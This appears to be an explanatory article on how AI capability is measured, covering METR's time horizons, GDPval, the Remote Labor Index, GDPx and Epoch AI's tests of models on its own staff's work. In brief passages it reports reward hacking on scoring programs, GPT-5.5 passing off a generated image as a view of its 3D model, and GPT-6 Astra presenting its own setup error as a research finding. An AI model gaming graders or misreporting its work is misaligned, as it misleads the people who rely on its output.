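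To learn how long a task takes people, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one contractor finishes in an hour, another takes four hours, and a third gives up after six, METR leaves out the third. It multiplies the other two times and takes the square root, which gives two hours. An ordinary average would give two and a half, because a slow time raises it more. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

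The AI then attempts the same tasks, using software that gives it tools and lets it work over many steps. METR adjusts this software on a few practice tasks, then runs the AI six times on each task in the main suite. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an AI gets credit by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct the scores where they find it.

Finally, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. The chance of success is high for tasks of a few seconds and falls as they get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is defined the same way. In the original study, the 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons.

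### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long the AI works. When the AI succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the contractors were. It may write a program in one go where a person would build it up in stages, and it has to look up fewer things.

An AI's chance of success can vary widely among tasks that take people about the same time. METR put GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate therefore comes largely from differences between tasks, and someone who uses the system for one kind of work could find it almost perfect or nearly useless.

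A long task must also be more than a collection of short ones. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour.

None of these measures gives the share of jobs that AI could do. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that company bosses have radically changed strategy because they expect that AI could replace whole departments, which the chart doesn't measure. METR gives three reasons why AI with a horizon of eight hours, a full working day, would not be able to automate all jobs. The contractors had little context, so eight hours is how long the work would take a new hire or freelancer, not someone who knows the project. The tasks come from a few technical fields. Most jobs also involve other people and results that a program can't grade.

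Time horizons vary widely between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to existing benchmarks and found horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in programming, competition mathematics and science questions. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required a system to use a computer by looking at the screen, although they were growing at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was doubling about every 20 months. METR doubted that the measure made sense for questions about videos, since watching an hour-long video takes an hour but answering a question about it takes perhaps seconds.

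### From 50% to 95%

METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, are about 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%. Two points are enough to work out the whole curve. It is simplest to write it in terms of odds, the number of successes for each failure:

odds = (h / t)^b

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1, or one success per failure. At 80% there are four successes per failure, so

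4 = (720 minutes / 70 minutes)^b

and b is the logarithm of 4 divided by the logarithm of 10.3, about 0.595. Each doubling of a task's length then divides the odds by about 1.5. That is a gentle slope, and on it a 24-hour task would still have a 40% chance of success.

It also means that higher success rates require far shorter tasks. A 95% success rate is 19 successes per failure, and solving (720 / t)^0.595 = 19 gives a task length t of about five minutes.

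| Success rate | Task length implied by the curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolated from the first two, and it would be a mistake to rely on them. One problem is that the 50% horizon of 12 hours is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the 80% horizon stays at 70 minutes, the 95% horizon would be about 14 minutes with a 50% horizon of 5 hours, but 45 seconds with one of 66 hours. A longer 50% horizon shortens the 95% horizon because it flattens the line through the two points.

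The curve's shape is also based on the assumption that only length makes success less likely, but an AI can fail a five-minute task because the instructions are ambiguous or the scoring program has a bug. If such faults made success impossible on 3% of short tasks, even a perfect system could pass only 97% of them. It would have no 99% horizon, but the fitted curve would still produce one.

METR declines to publish a 99% horizon for similar reasons. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same rate as those at 50% and 80%, because those two trends are so similar. Even if that is right, it doesn't establish how long a task one can safely hand over today.

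### Running out of long tasks

A logistic fit needs failures as well as successes. If a system completes most of the longest tasks, many curves fit the results about equally well, and some cross 50% at lengths far beyond any task in the suite. In the original suite, most of the tasks that determined the horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

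Early in 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the measure, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, and the rest had estimated times. The extra tasks still narrowed the uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

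The revision also showed how much a horizon depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, though neither model had changed. Because horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had also switched to new testing software, which had a smaller effect overall. On the old tasks, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with one program and 164 with the other.

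Opus 4.6 soon solved some of the hardest tasks in the enlarged suite, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its ability, as Lee explains. METR's central estimate for the model was 12 hours, twice the estimate of about six hours for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. The doubling seemed to show progress speeding up, but David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy." The interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, which starts below GPT-5.2's central estimate and extends to 11 times that estimate.

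On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes the excitement that followed on social media over a model at the upper edge of METR's range. The model was plainly very capable, but METR's suite had too few harder tasks to show whether the model's horizon was 16 hours or several times that.

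### The November 2026 update

METR responded with longer tasks and tasks that a program can't grade. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises press accounts that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold each year, compared with just over threefold at the original study's seven-month rate.

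Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. No one has had a group of engineers work on each of these tasks for a week and recorded how many finished. Errors in the estimates could distort both the horizon and its growth rate, because the longest tasks affect only the newest models' results. Suppose a model with a 12-hour horizon is followed seven months later by one with a 40-hour horizon. The horizon has doubled about every four months. If the long tasks would actually take people half as long as the experts estimated, the second model's horizon is 20 hours, and the doubling time is nine and a half months.

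METR also asked models to do work that calls for judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

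Models did improve on the design task. METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Evidently, a design can come close to the bar, or just pass it, without METR wanting to run it. The result shows that the models' designs were inadequate, but not how far they are from a person's. That would require knowing how many first drafts by METR's own researchers the same reviewers would have thought useful.

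One explanation for the difference is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well in programming and mathematics because a program can check the answer immediately. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined and may take years to become clear. Training on checkable tasks may still improve judgement somewhat, but the update includes too few judgement tasks to predict how quickly. Matt Putz of METR acknowledged that work requiring judgement is much harder to study and quantify.

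Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long questioned what benchmarks show about real work, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. AI companies' own records also show models falling short. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents succeeded 46% of the time on research tasks of two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 to 41 times as long as those observed inside OpenAI and Google.

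### Objections to the tasks

Witkin argues that the tasks are so contrived that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Much of the support for this comes from METR itself. Kwa and colleagues had listed five ways their tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every answer, which leaves little room for value judgements. No other people or AI agents take part. Resources are seldom scarce, a single mistake seldom ruins the result, and the environment rarely changes unless the AI changes it.

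They also rated the tasks that take people a minute or more on 16 kinds of "messiness", and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result because the messier tasks are more realistic.

METR acknowledges that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour, and later found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. But it defends the trend in time horizons, which Kwa and colleagues also measured on subsets of tasks chosen by length or messiness and on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On that benchmark, the time horizon doubled in under three months, faster than on METR's own tasks, though the times people would need were estimates.

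This is a good answer to someone who doubts that AI has been improving exponentially at programming, but a weaker one to Witkin, who mainly objects to how long the measured horizons are. A horizon that is 50 times too long for some kind of real work can still double at the expected rate. But the 30% figure describes the models of early 2025, whose horizons were an hour or less, so it isn't evidence against systems that complete week-long tasks. The judgement tasks in the November update support Witkin's view better because they were tested on current models.

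Witkin also worries that models have memorised some answers. About a third of HCAST tasks have solutions online. Of the 35 groups of HCAST tasks that Witkin could identify in METR's suite, 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. METR keeps other tasks private and requires companies that run models for it not to retain those tasks. Memorised answers could still raise scores on some tasks and not others, which would distort the curve's shape as well as raise it.

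### Objections to the human times

The other main criticism concerns the contractors. METR's HCAST team recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and 140 people made 563 attempts. The time-horizon study used 286 successful attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task. Witkin calls it unscientific "in the extreme" to generalise from so few people, all from the same social network, to software engineers in general.

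Witkin also objects that METR paid the contractors by the hour, at $50 to $100, so slower workers earned more. But METR also offered bonuses for success and speed. Anyone who succeeded received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people had spent on the task, and the fastest received a further bonus of their full rate multiplied by that average. For example, on a task that takes four hours on average, a contractor on $75 an hour who was fastest, at three hours, would earn $225 in wages and $450 in bonuses. A contractor on the same rate who succeeded but wasn't the fastest would have to spend seven hours on the task to earn as much. Contractors therefore had an incentive to work slowly only if they didn't expect to be the fastest.

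METR replies that its contractors are skilled professionals, mostly from leading universities, and should not be taken for average workers or for experts on the project. It believes its times are probably too long, because people who do similar work every day would already know the background and might finish in one hour a task that METR counts as two. Kwa and colleagues also varied their data at random 10,000 times and found that their projected date for a one-month horizon was not especially sensitive to the choice of tasks or to the other sources of noise they examined.

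ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's time horizons in a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Including the uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals 14% wider. Tasks on which many people give up are harder than the times of the few who finish suggest, so accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, making AI look more capable. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people's times typically differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

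The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is partly because, if every task really takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. Only an error that varies with task length can change the trend. For instance, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and recent progress look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test for that and has asked METR for the data.

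Witkin is right that a claim like "this model can do 12-hour tasks" is based on a small and unusual group of contractors. The figure could plausibly be off by a factor of two or three in either direction. But time horizons have grown from minutes to days since 2023, and no plausible change in the choice of contractors would eliminate that growth.

### The 50% bar

The remaining dispute is about success rates. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Marcus thought that some of the graph made sense and some did not, and that an intriguing graph need not mean very much. A reader's comment on Marcus's later essay, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, explains the problem with a 50% threshold. According to the comment, a system that succeeds half the time can be extremely valuable if a person reviews its output and discards the bad results before anyone uses them, but it is a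 disaster if the output goes straight to a customer. The commenter estimates that autonomous commercial use requires a success rate between 95% and 99.9%.

METR responds that it also publishes the 80% horizon, and that 50% is the point it can measure best. There is a statistical case for using 50%, because near the middle of the curve a system's successes and failures both help to locate the curve, while a 99% horizon depends on a handful of failures among hundreds of attempts. The 50% horizon is a sensible choice for tracking progress, but a business can't use it to decide what to delegate.

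Retrying only partly solves the problem. GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. Suppose it always succeeded on another third and succeeded half the time on the rest. Five attempts would then produce at least one success on about 66% of the tasks, compared with 97% if every attempt at every task were an independent coin toss. More attempts could never raise the figure above 67%. Retrying also requires identifying the successful attempt. A program can do this on METR's tasks, but in a workplace it may take a person nearly as long as doing the original work.

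### Comparing what people and AI achieve for the same money

METR has since proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, which doesn't use a pass mark. As The Decoder describes it in *METR introduces a new metric*, this is the budget at which people and an AI system would produce the same improvement. The AI produces more than people for the same money on smaller budgets, and less on larger ones. In earlier tests, METR had noticed that AI agents often beat people when budgets were small and tasks easy, but fell behind as budgets and difficulty increased.

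METR finds the horizon by plotting improvement against spending, for people and for the AI, and seeing where the two lines cross. Spending includes wages, the cost of running the AI, and the computing needed for experiments. Counting that computing matters in AI research, where an experiment can cost much more than the time of whoever planned it.

The first test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that failed.

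Six AI models then worked on the problem separately, each with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. They started from the 78th record, set in March 2026, when the volunteers had found most of the obvious improvements. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5%. METR's estimates of the expenditure horizon ranged from zero to $3,300.

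At $2,500 for each 1%, people would gain about 1.3% for $3,300, so the best model had also gained about 1.3% when the lines crossed at that amount. With the full $10,000, people would be expected to gain 4%, far more than any of the models did. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were unoriginal, and singled out one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 for praise.

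These amounts depend heavily on the human estimate, which METR calls very uncertain. Once an AI stops improving and its line is flat, the crossing point moves in proportion to the cost of human work. For a model stuck at a 1.5% improvement, the crossing point would be $3,750 if each 1% costs $2,500 in human work, and $7,500 if it costs $5,000. The human figure may well be too low for this comparison, because it draws on the whole history of the speedrun, including early improvements that were probably easier to find, while the AI models had to start near the end. If each further 1% now costs people more than $2,500, the models did better than their horizons suggest.

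The expenditure horizon has an advantage over the time horizon that should last as models improve. METR doesn't have to keep finding longer tasks, because a better system achieves more on the same one. But the method needs a project with records of what people achieved and enough information to estimate what it cost them, and few areas of research keep records as good as the speedrun's. This first test also predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, whose horizons could be much higher.

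## Finished work compared with that of paid professionals

METR's measures need either a program that can grade the result or a project with unusually good records of what people spent on it. Most office work has neither. No program can decide whether a sales presentation would satisfy a manager, but an experienced salesperson can pick the better of two. In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark based on that kind of judgement. A month later Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released the Remote Labor Index. Models that came close to professionals on GDPval scored close to zero on the Remote Labor Index.

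### How GDPval works

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, started from the US economy rather than a list of abilities. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of gross domestic product, including manufacturing, finance, healthcare and government. In each sector, they selected the occupations with the highest total wages that consist mainly of computer work. They had GPT-4o classify every task listed for an occupation in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance and frequency. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

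OpenAI then recruited people from these occupations to write tasks based on work they had done. Applicants needed at least four years' experience, and those OpenAI chose averaged 14. For each task, they wrote a request, attached any files it needed, and supplied their own finished work. At least three reviewers checked each of the 1,320 tasks. Half of the tasks take a professional four hours or less, but a few very long ones raise the average to about seven.

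Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one task for the audio technician of a touring band. The technician must produce a one-page PDF diagram of the stage, with icons for five musicians' amplifiers, microphones and loudspeakers, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The instructions include who sings, who wears earpieces, and that the drummer's loudspeaker belongs at about the ten o'clock position.

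For 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, OpenAI had other professionals from the same occupation compare the AI's work with the original expert's. These judges read the request and the files, then ranked the deliverables without being told who had made them. Each comparison took more than an hour. OpenAI ran each model three times per task and had three people grade each result, for a total of 1,980 judgements per model. The judges could sometimes guess which deliverable came from an AI, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name.

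### Results, and how far judges agree

In 2025 the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons with professionals' work. Patwardhan and colleagues reported win rates of 39.0% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for GPT-4o, a model from the year before.

GPT-5.2 reached parity with the professionals soon afterwards, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. The leaderboard on Mercor's *GDPval* page lists a top score of 79.9% on the 220 public tasks. Ties may be counted differently in that score than in the 47.6%, because OpenAI's public leaderboard lists wins and wins plus ties separately, as Epoch AI explains. OpenAI has written an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI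 Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

A win rate depends on the judges, and GDPval's judges agreed only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement by scoring a vote for the AI as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a vote for the person as 0, then subtracting the difference between two judges' scores from 1. Judges who chose at random, with no ties, would agree 50% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and every judge were equally likely to miss it, 71% agreement would mean each judge was wrong about 18% of the time. Errors of that size pull win rates towards 50%, so an AI whose work was always better would win only about 82% of comparisons. The real limit is probably higher, because judges agree more when one deliverable is plainly worse. Still, a score near 80% could mean the AI's work is better on nearly every task.

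Results also varied by file type, though this may partly reflect occupation, since different occupations produce different files. Claude did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, where judges liked its layout, and GPT-5 did best on plain text. Some of GPT-5's losses came from faults that had little to do with professional skill. More than half of the PDFs it generated contained stray black squares. OpenAI's researchers wrote a longer prompt that told the model to turn each page into an image and inspect it before submitting. The squares disappeared, the rate of egregious formatting errors in slides fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points.

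The detail in the requests also helped the models. Judges rated 89% of the requests as well specified, meaning as clear and detailed as they would expect in real life. In a separate experiment, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length by leaving out details such as where to find a number in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 then did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

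Artificial Analysis runs the same tasks under the name GDPval-AA but compares models with one another. It gives them a web browser and a command line, then converts the results of blind comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, nine points ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full and ten ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The margins of error are about 26 points, so any of the three could be the best. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Under the usual Elo formula, Claude's 266-point lead over DeepSeek means it would win about 82% of their comparisons. The list includes no human professionals, so it can't show how the models compare with people.

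### Letting the AI try first

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by giving each task to an AI first. The professional reads the AI's work, keeps it if it is good enough, and otherwise does the whole task alone. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the time the AI takes, R is the time to review its work, w is the chance that the work is good enough, and H is the time the professional needs without AI. The researchers use the model's win rate for w. In their data H averages 404 minutes and R 109 minutes.

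GPT-5 finished a task in roughly four and a half minutes, about 90 times faster than the professionals, who took 404 minutes. But a professional who uses the model also has to spend 109 minutes reviewing its output, and has to do the task themselves if the output falls short. With a win rate of 39%, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working without the model.

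They also considered a professional who keeps asking for new versions until one is acceptable. The expected time is then (M + R) / w, which is 291 minutes for GPT-5.

| Model | Win rate | Speed, one try | Speed, repeated tries | Cost saving, one try | Cost saving, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
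| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

A figure below 1 means that using the AI wastes time or money. The break-even win rate for a single try is (M + R) / H, about 28%. GPT-4o falls below that rate and slows a professional down, while o4-mini is close to it and makes hardly any difference.

The formula also implies a limit on how much better models can speed up the work. At a win rate of 80%, one try would make the professional about 2.1 times as fast. Even at 100%, the professional would be only 3.6 times as fast, because someone still spends 109 minutes checking. Any further speedup would have to come from faster review, or from trusting the AI enough to skip it.

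These savings are calculated, not observed in people at work, and several of the assumptions are doubtful. A professional would often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again, so the true saving could be larger. Patwardhan and colleagues add that later tries should succeed more often, since the professional can tell the AI what went wrong. But the formula for repeated tries uses the same chance of success for every task, while METR found that a model fails some tasks on every try. The formula also leaves out the cost of a disastrous mistake that the reviewer misses.

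### The Remote Labor Index

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The researchers collected them from 358 people on Upwork, an online marketplace for contract work. Each submission included a brief, the input files, the finished work, and the time and money it took. The researchers started with 550 projects and kept 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. These had cost $143,991 in total. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and about $630.

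The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, because the researchers excluded physical work, work that requires talking to the client, and work whose success takes a long time to judge. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives examples. One client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. Another supplies a voice recording and wants a 60-second cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company. A third sends a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wants an accurate new plan, several furniture layouts and pictures of the redesigned bathroom.

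Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. Scale AI also reports the dollar value of those projects. The two measures can differ, since one architectural commission may cost as much as ten logos.

When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, they reported a best automation rate of 2.5%. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* attributes that rate to Manus and gives 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety published rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after that update, so the best current system may well score higher.

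Out of 240 projects, 2.5% is six and 15.8% is 38. Allowing for chance in the selection of projects, the 95% interval for Fable 5's rate is roughly 11% to 20%, far above any rate from 2025. But the Center had also moved to stronger software, which let the models operate graphical programs in a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A separate critic agent inspected each deliverable and sent it back for changes. The budget was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run and would otherwise have hit the limit too often. Some of the rise since Opus 4.6 therefore comes from the set-up, and nobody can tell how much without rerunning the older models.

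The Center tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge that opens and inspects the files. It set the judge's threshold so that its pass rate for earlier models matched the evaluators' 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the evaluators' 6.3%, and its pass rate for Opus 4.8 was also more than double theirs. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the evaluators did. One of GPT-5.5's deliverables shows how such a judge can go wrong. For the bathroom, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator as a view of that model. The judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are worst at operating 3D programs and others like them.

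### Why the results differ so much

GPT-5 had a 39% win rate on GDPval and automated 1.7% of the freelance projects. GPT-5.2 matched professionals on GDPval and automated 2.5%. The benchmarks must therefore differ in their tasks or scoring.

The difference in scoring probably doesn't explain the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. GDPval measures which deliverable a judge prefers, while the Remote Labor Index measures whether a client would accept the work. Acceptance should normally be easier to achieve, because a client can be content with work that is not the best available. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts re-examine GDPval comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", while about 29% of the ratings called the work bad or catastrophic and 23% judged GPT-5's version better after all. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons and 29% of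 those losses were unusable, about 18% of its deliverables were unfit for use. An acceptance test on GDPval would therefore have given GPT-5 a score of roughly 80%, which would widen the gap between the benchmarks.

Scoring may still matter, because a GDPval judge can prefer a flawed report if the other one has worse flaws, while a client may reject a whole project over a single defect. A freelance project often has several parts that all have to be right, such as the floor plan, the layouts and the bathroom pictures.

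The kind of work probably explains most of the difference. OpenAI chose occupations by their total wages and by how digital they are, so GDPval consists largely of jobs that produce documents, spreadsheets and slides. A language model can produce all of these with a few lines of code. The Remote Labor Index follows the freelance market, where clients buy 3D models, architectural drawings, animation, music and games. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page also lists software and data analysis among the projects, but many of the others require the AI to work in graphical programs and judge by eye or ear whether the result is right. GDPval has a few such tasks too. On GDPval, the strongest models of 2025 came close to parity with professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but did much worse in some other sectors.

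Project length seems to matter less, although the median freelance project takes nearly three times as long as the median GDPval task. Win rates on GDPval fell steadily as tasks got longer, but the success rate on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly with the time people needed. The Center for AI Safety concluded that METR's time-horizon method doesn't fit this work. For example, models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that takes a person hours.

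The freelance projects also do not test whether an AI can find out what a client wants. Like GDPval's tasks, they come with a written brief and all the necessary files, and the researchers left out projects that involved conversation. Clients' briefs may rely more on unstated trade conventions than OpenAI's carefully reviewed requests do, but it is unknown how much this lowers the scores.

GDPval is the better guide for an employer who commissions reports and spreadsheets, and the Remote Labor Index for one who commissions animation. Neither percentage is the share of the economy's work that AI can do, because neither set of tasks is a random sample of that work.

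### GDPx and Agents' Last Exam

As models passed the professionals on GDPval, other groups wrote longer assignments. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released GDPx in early November 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing occupations by their share of GDP is a mistake, because AI's impact is uneven and many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. SemiAnalysis left out government and real estate and chose 11 fields where it expects frontier models to matter most, including chip design, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading and AI research.

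GDPx has 206 tasks. In a typical finance task, according to the business site Under30CEO, an AI joins a simulated deal in which a private equity fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The AI has to find the relevant facts among some 2,000 files. The time limit is normally eight hours. Each model makes three attempts, and every field counts equally towards the total.

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 10.9% and cost $16 a task, compared with $51 for Opus 5.5. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had raised the top score to 19.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 16.4%.

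Scores are this low partly because GDPx gives no credit for partly correct answers in law and finance. At launch, every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. The 11 fields are weighted equally, so Opus 5.5's 12% overall, with zeros in those two fields, means it averaged nearly 15% in the other nine. Safety filters also lowered some scores, because they can stop a model from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI act as people intend). Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first at launch. Kan and colleagues think the rankings with and without them are both defensible. A filter makes a model less useful to a biologist, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

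These scores are pass rates, not comparisons with a professional's work, so 19.3% doesn't mean that the AI is a fifth as good as an expert. A human baseline on the same tasks might be well below 100%. Mercor's accountants scored only 37% under similarly strict grading. According to Tamindir, the tasks come from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. Like Mercor, these start-ups therefore have a commercial interest in the results. GDPx is most useful for separating the best models from one another, which is what its makers built it to do. But with 206 tasks, a difference of under a point, like that between Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon, could easily be luck.

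Agents' Last Exam also consists of long professional assignments, but across 55 fields. In mid-2026, OpenAI reported a score of 53.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 13.1 points above Claude Fable 5. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on the version that gives partial credit, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. Kan and colleagues criticise how both this test and GDPval select their fields.

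That lead is uncertain because the two scores cover different sets of tasks. Astra's covers all 122, while Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had been used. If Fable averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 46% to 54%, depending on how it would have done on the other nine. That could change Astra's lead by almost four points in either direction, but it probably wouldn't change the ranking.

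The two tests have different tasks and different rules for credit, so scores of about 50 and 19 also don't show that the assignments in Agents' Last Exam are easier. An AI that gets most of every assignment right but finishes none perfectly can score 80% with partial credit and zero without it.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, has tested models on its own staff's jobs. A company can do this without defining a typical occupation, and the people judging the results already know what they would accept from a colleague. In an earlier attempt, Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI some of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. He expected that to change by the end of the decade.

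Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how the larger version gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use the same tools as employees. Epoch AI wrote requirements for each task that were strict enough that if a model met all of them, the task could be given to an AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

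Hong and colleagues caution against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, and a reader who knew only that most of the report was correct could have published that false finding.

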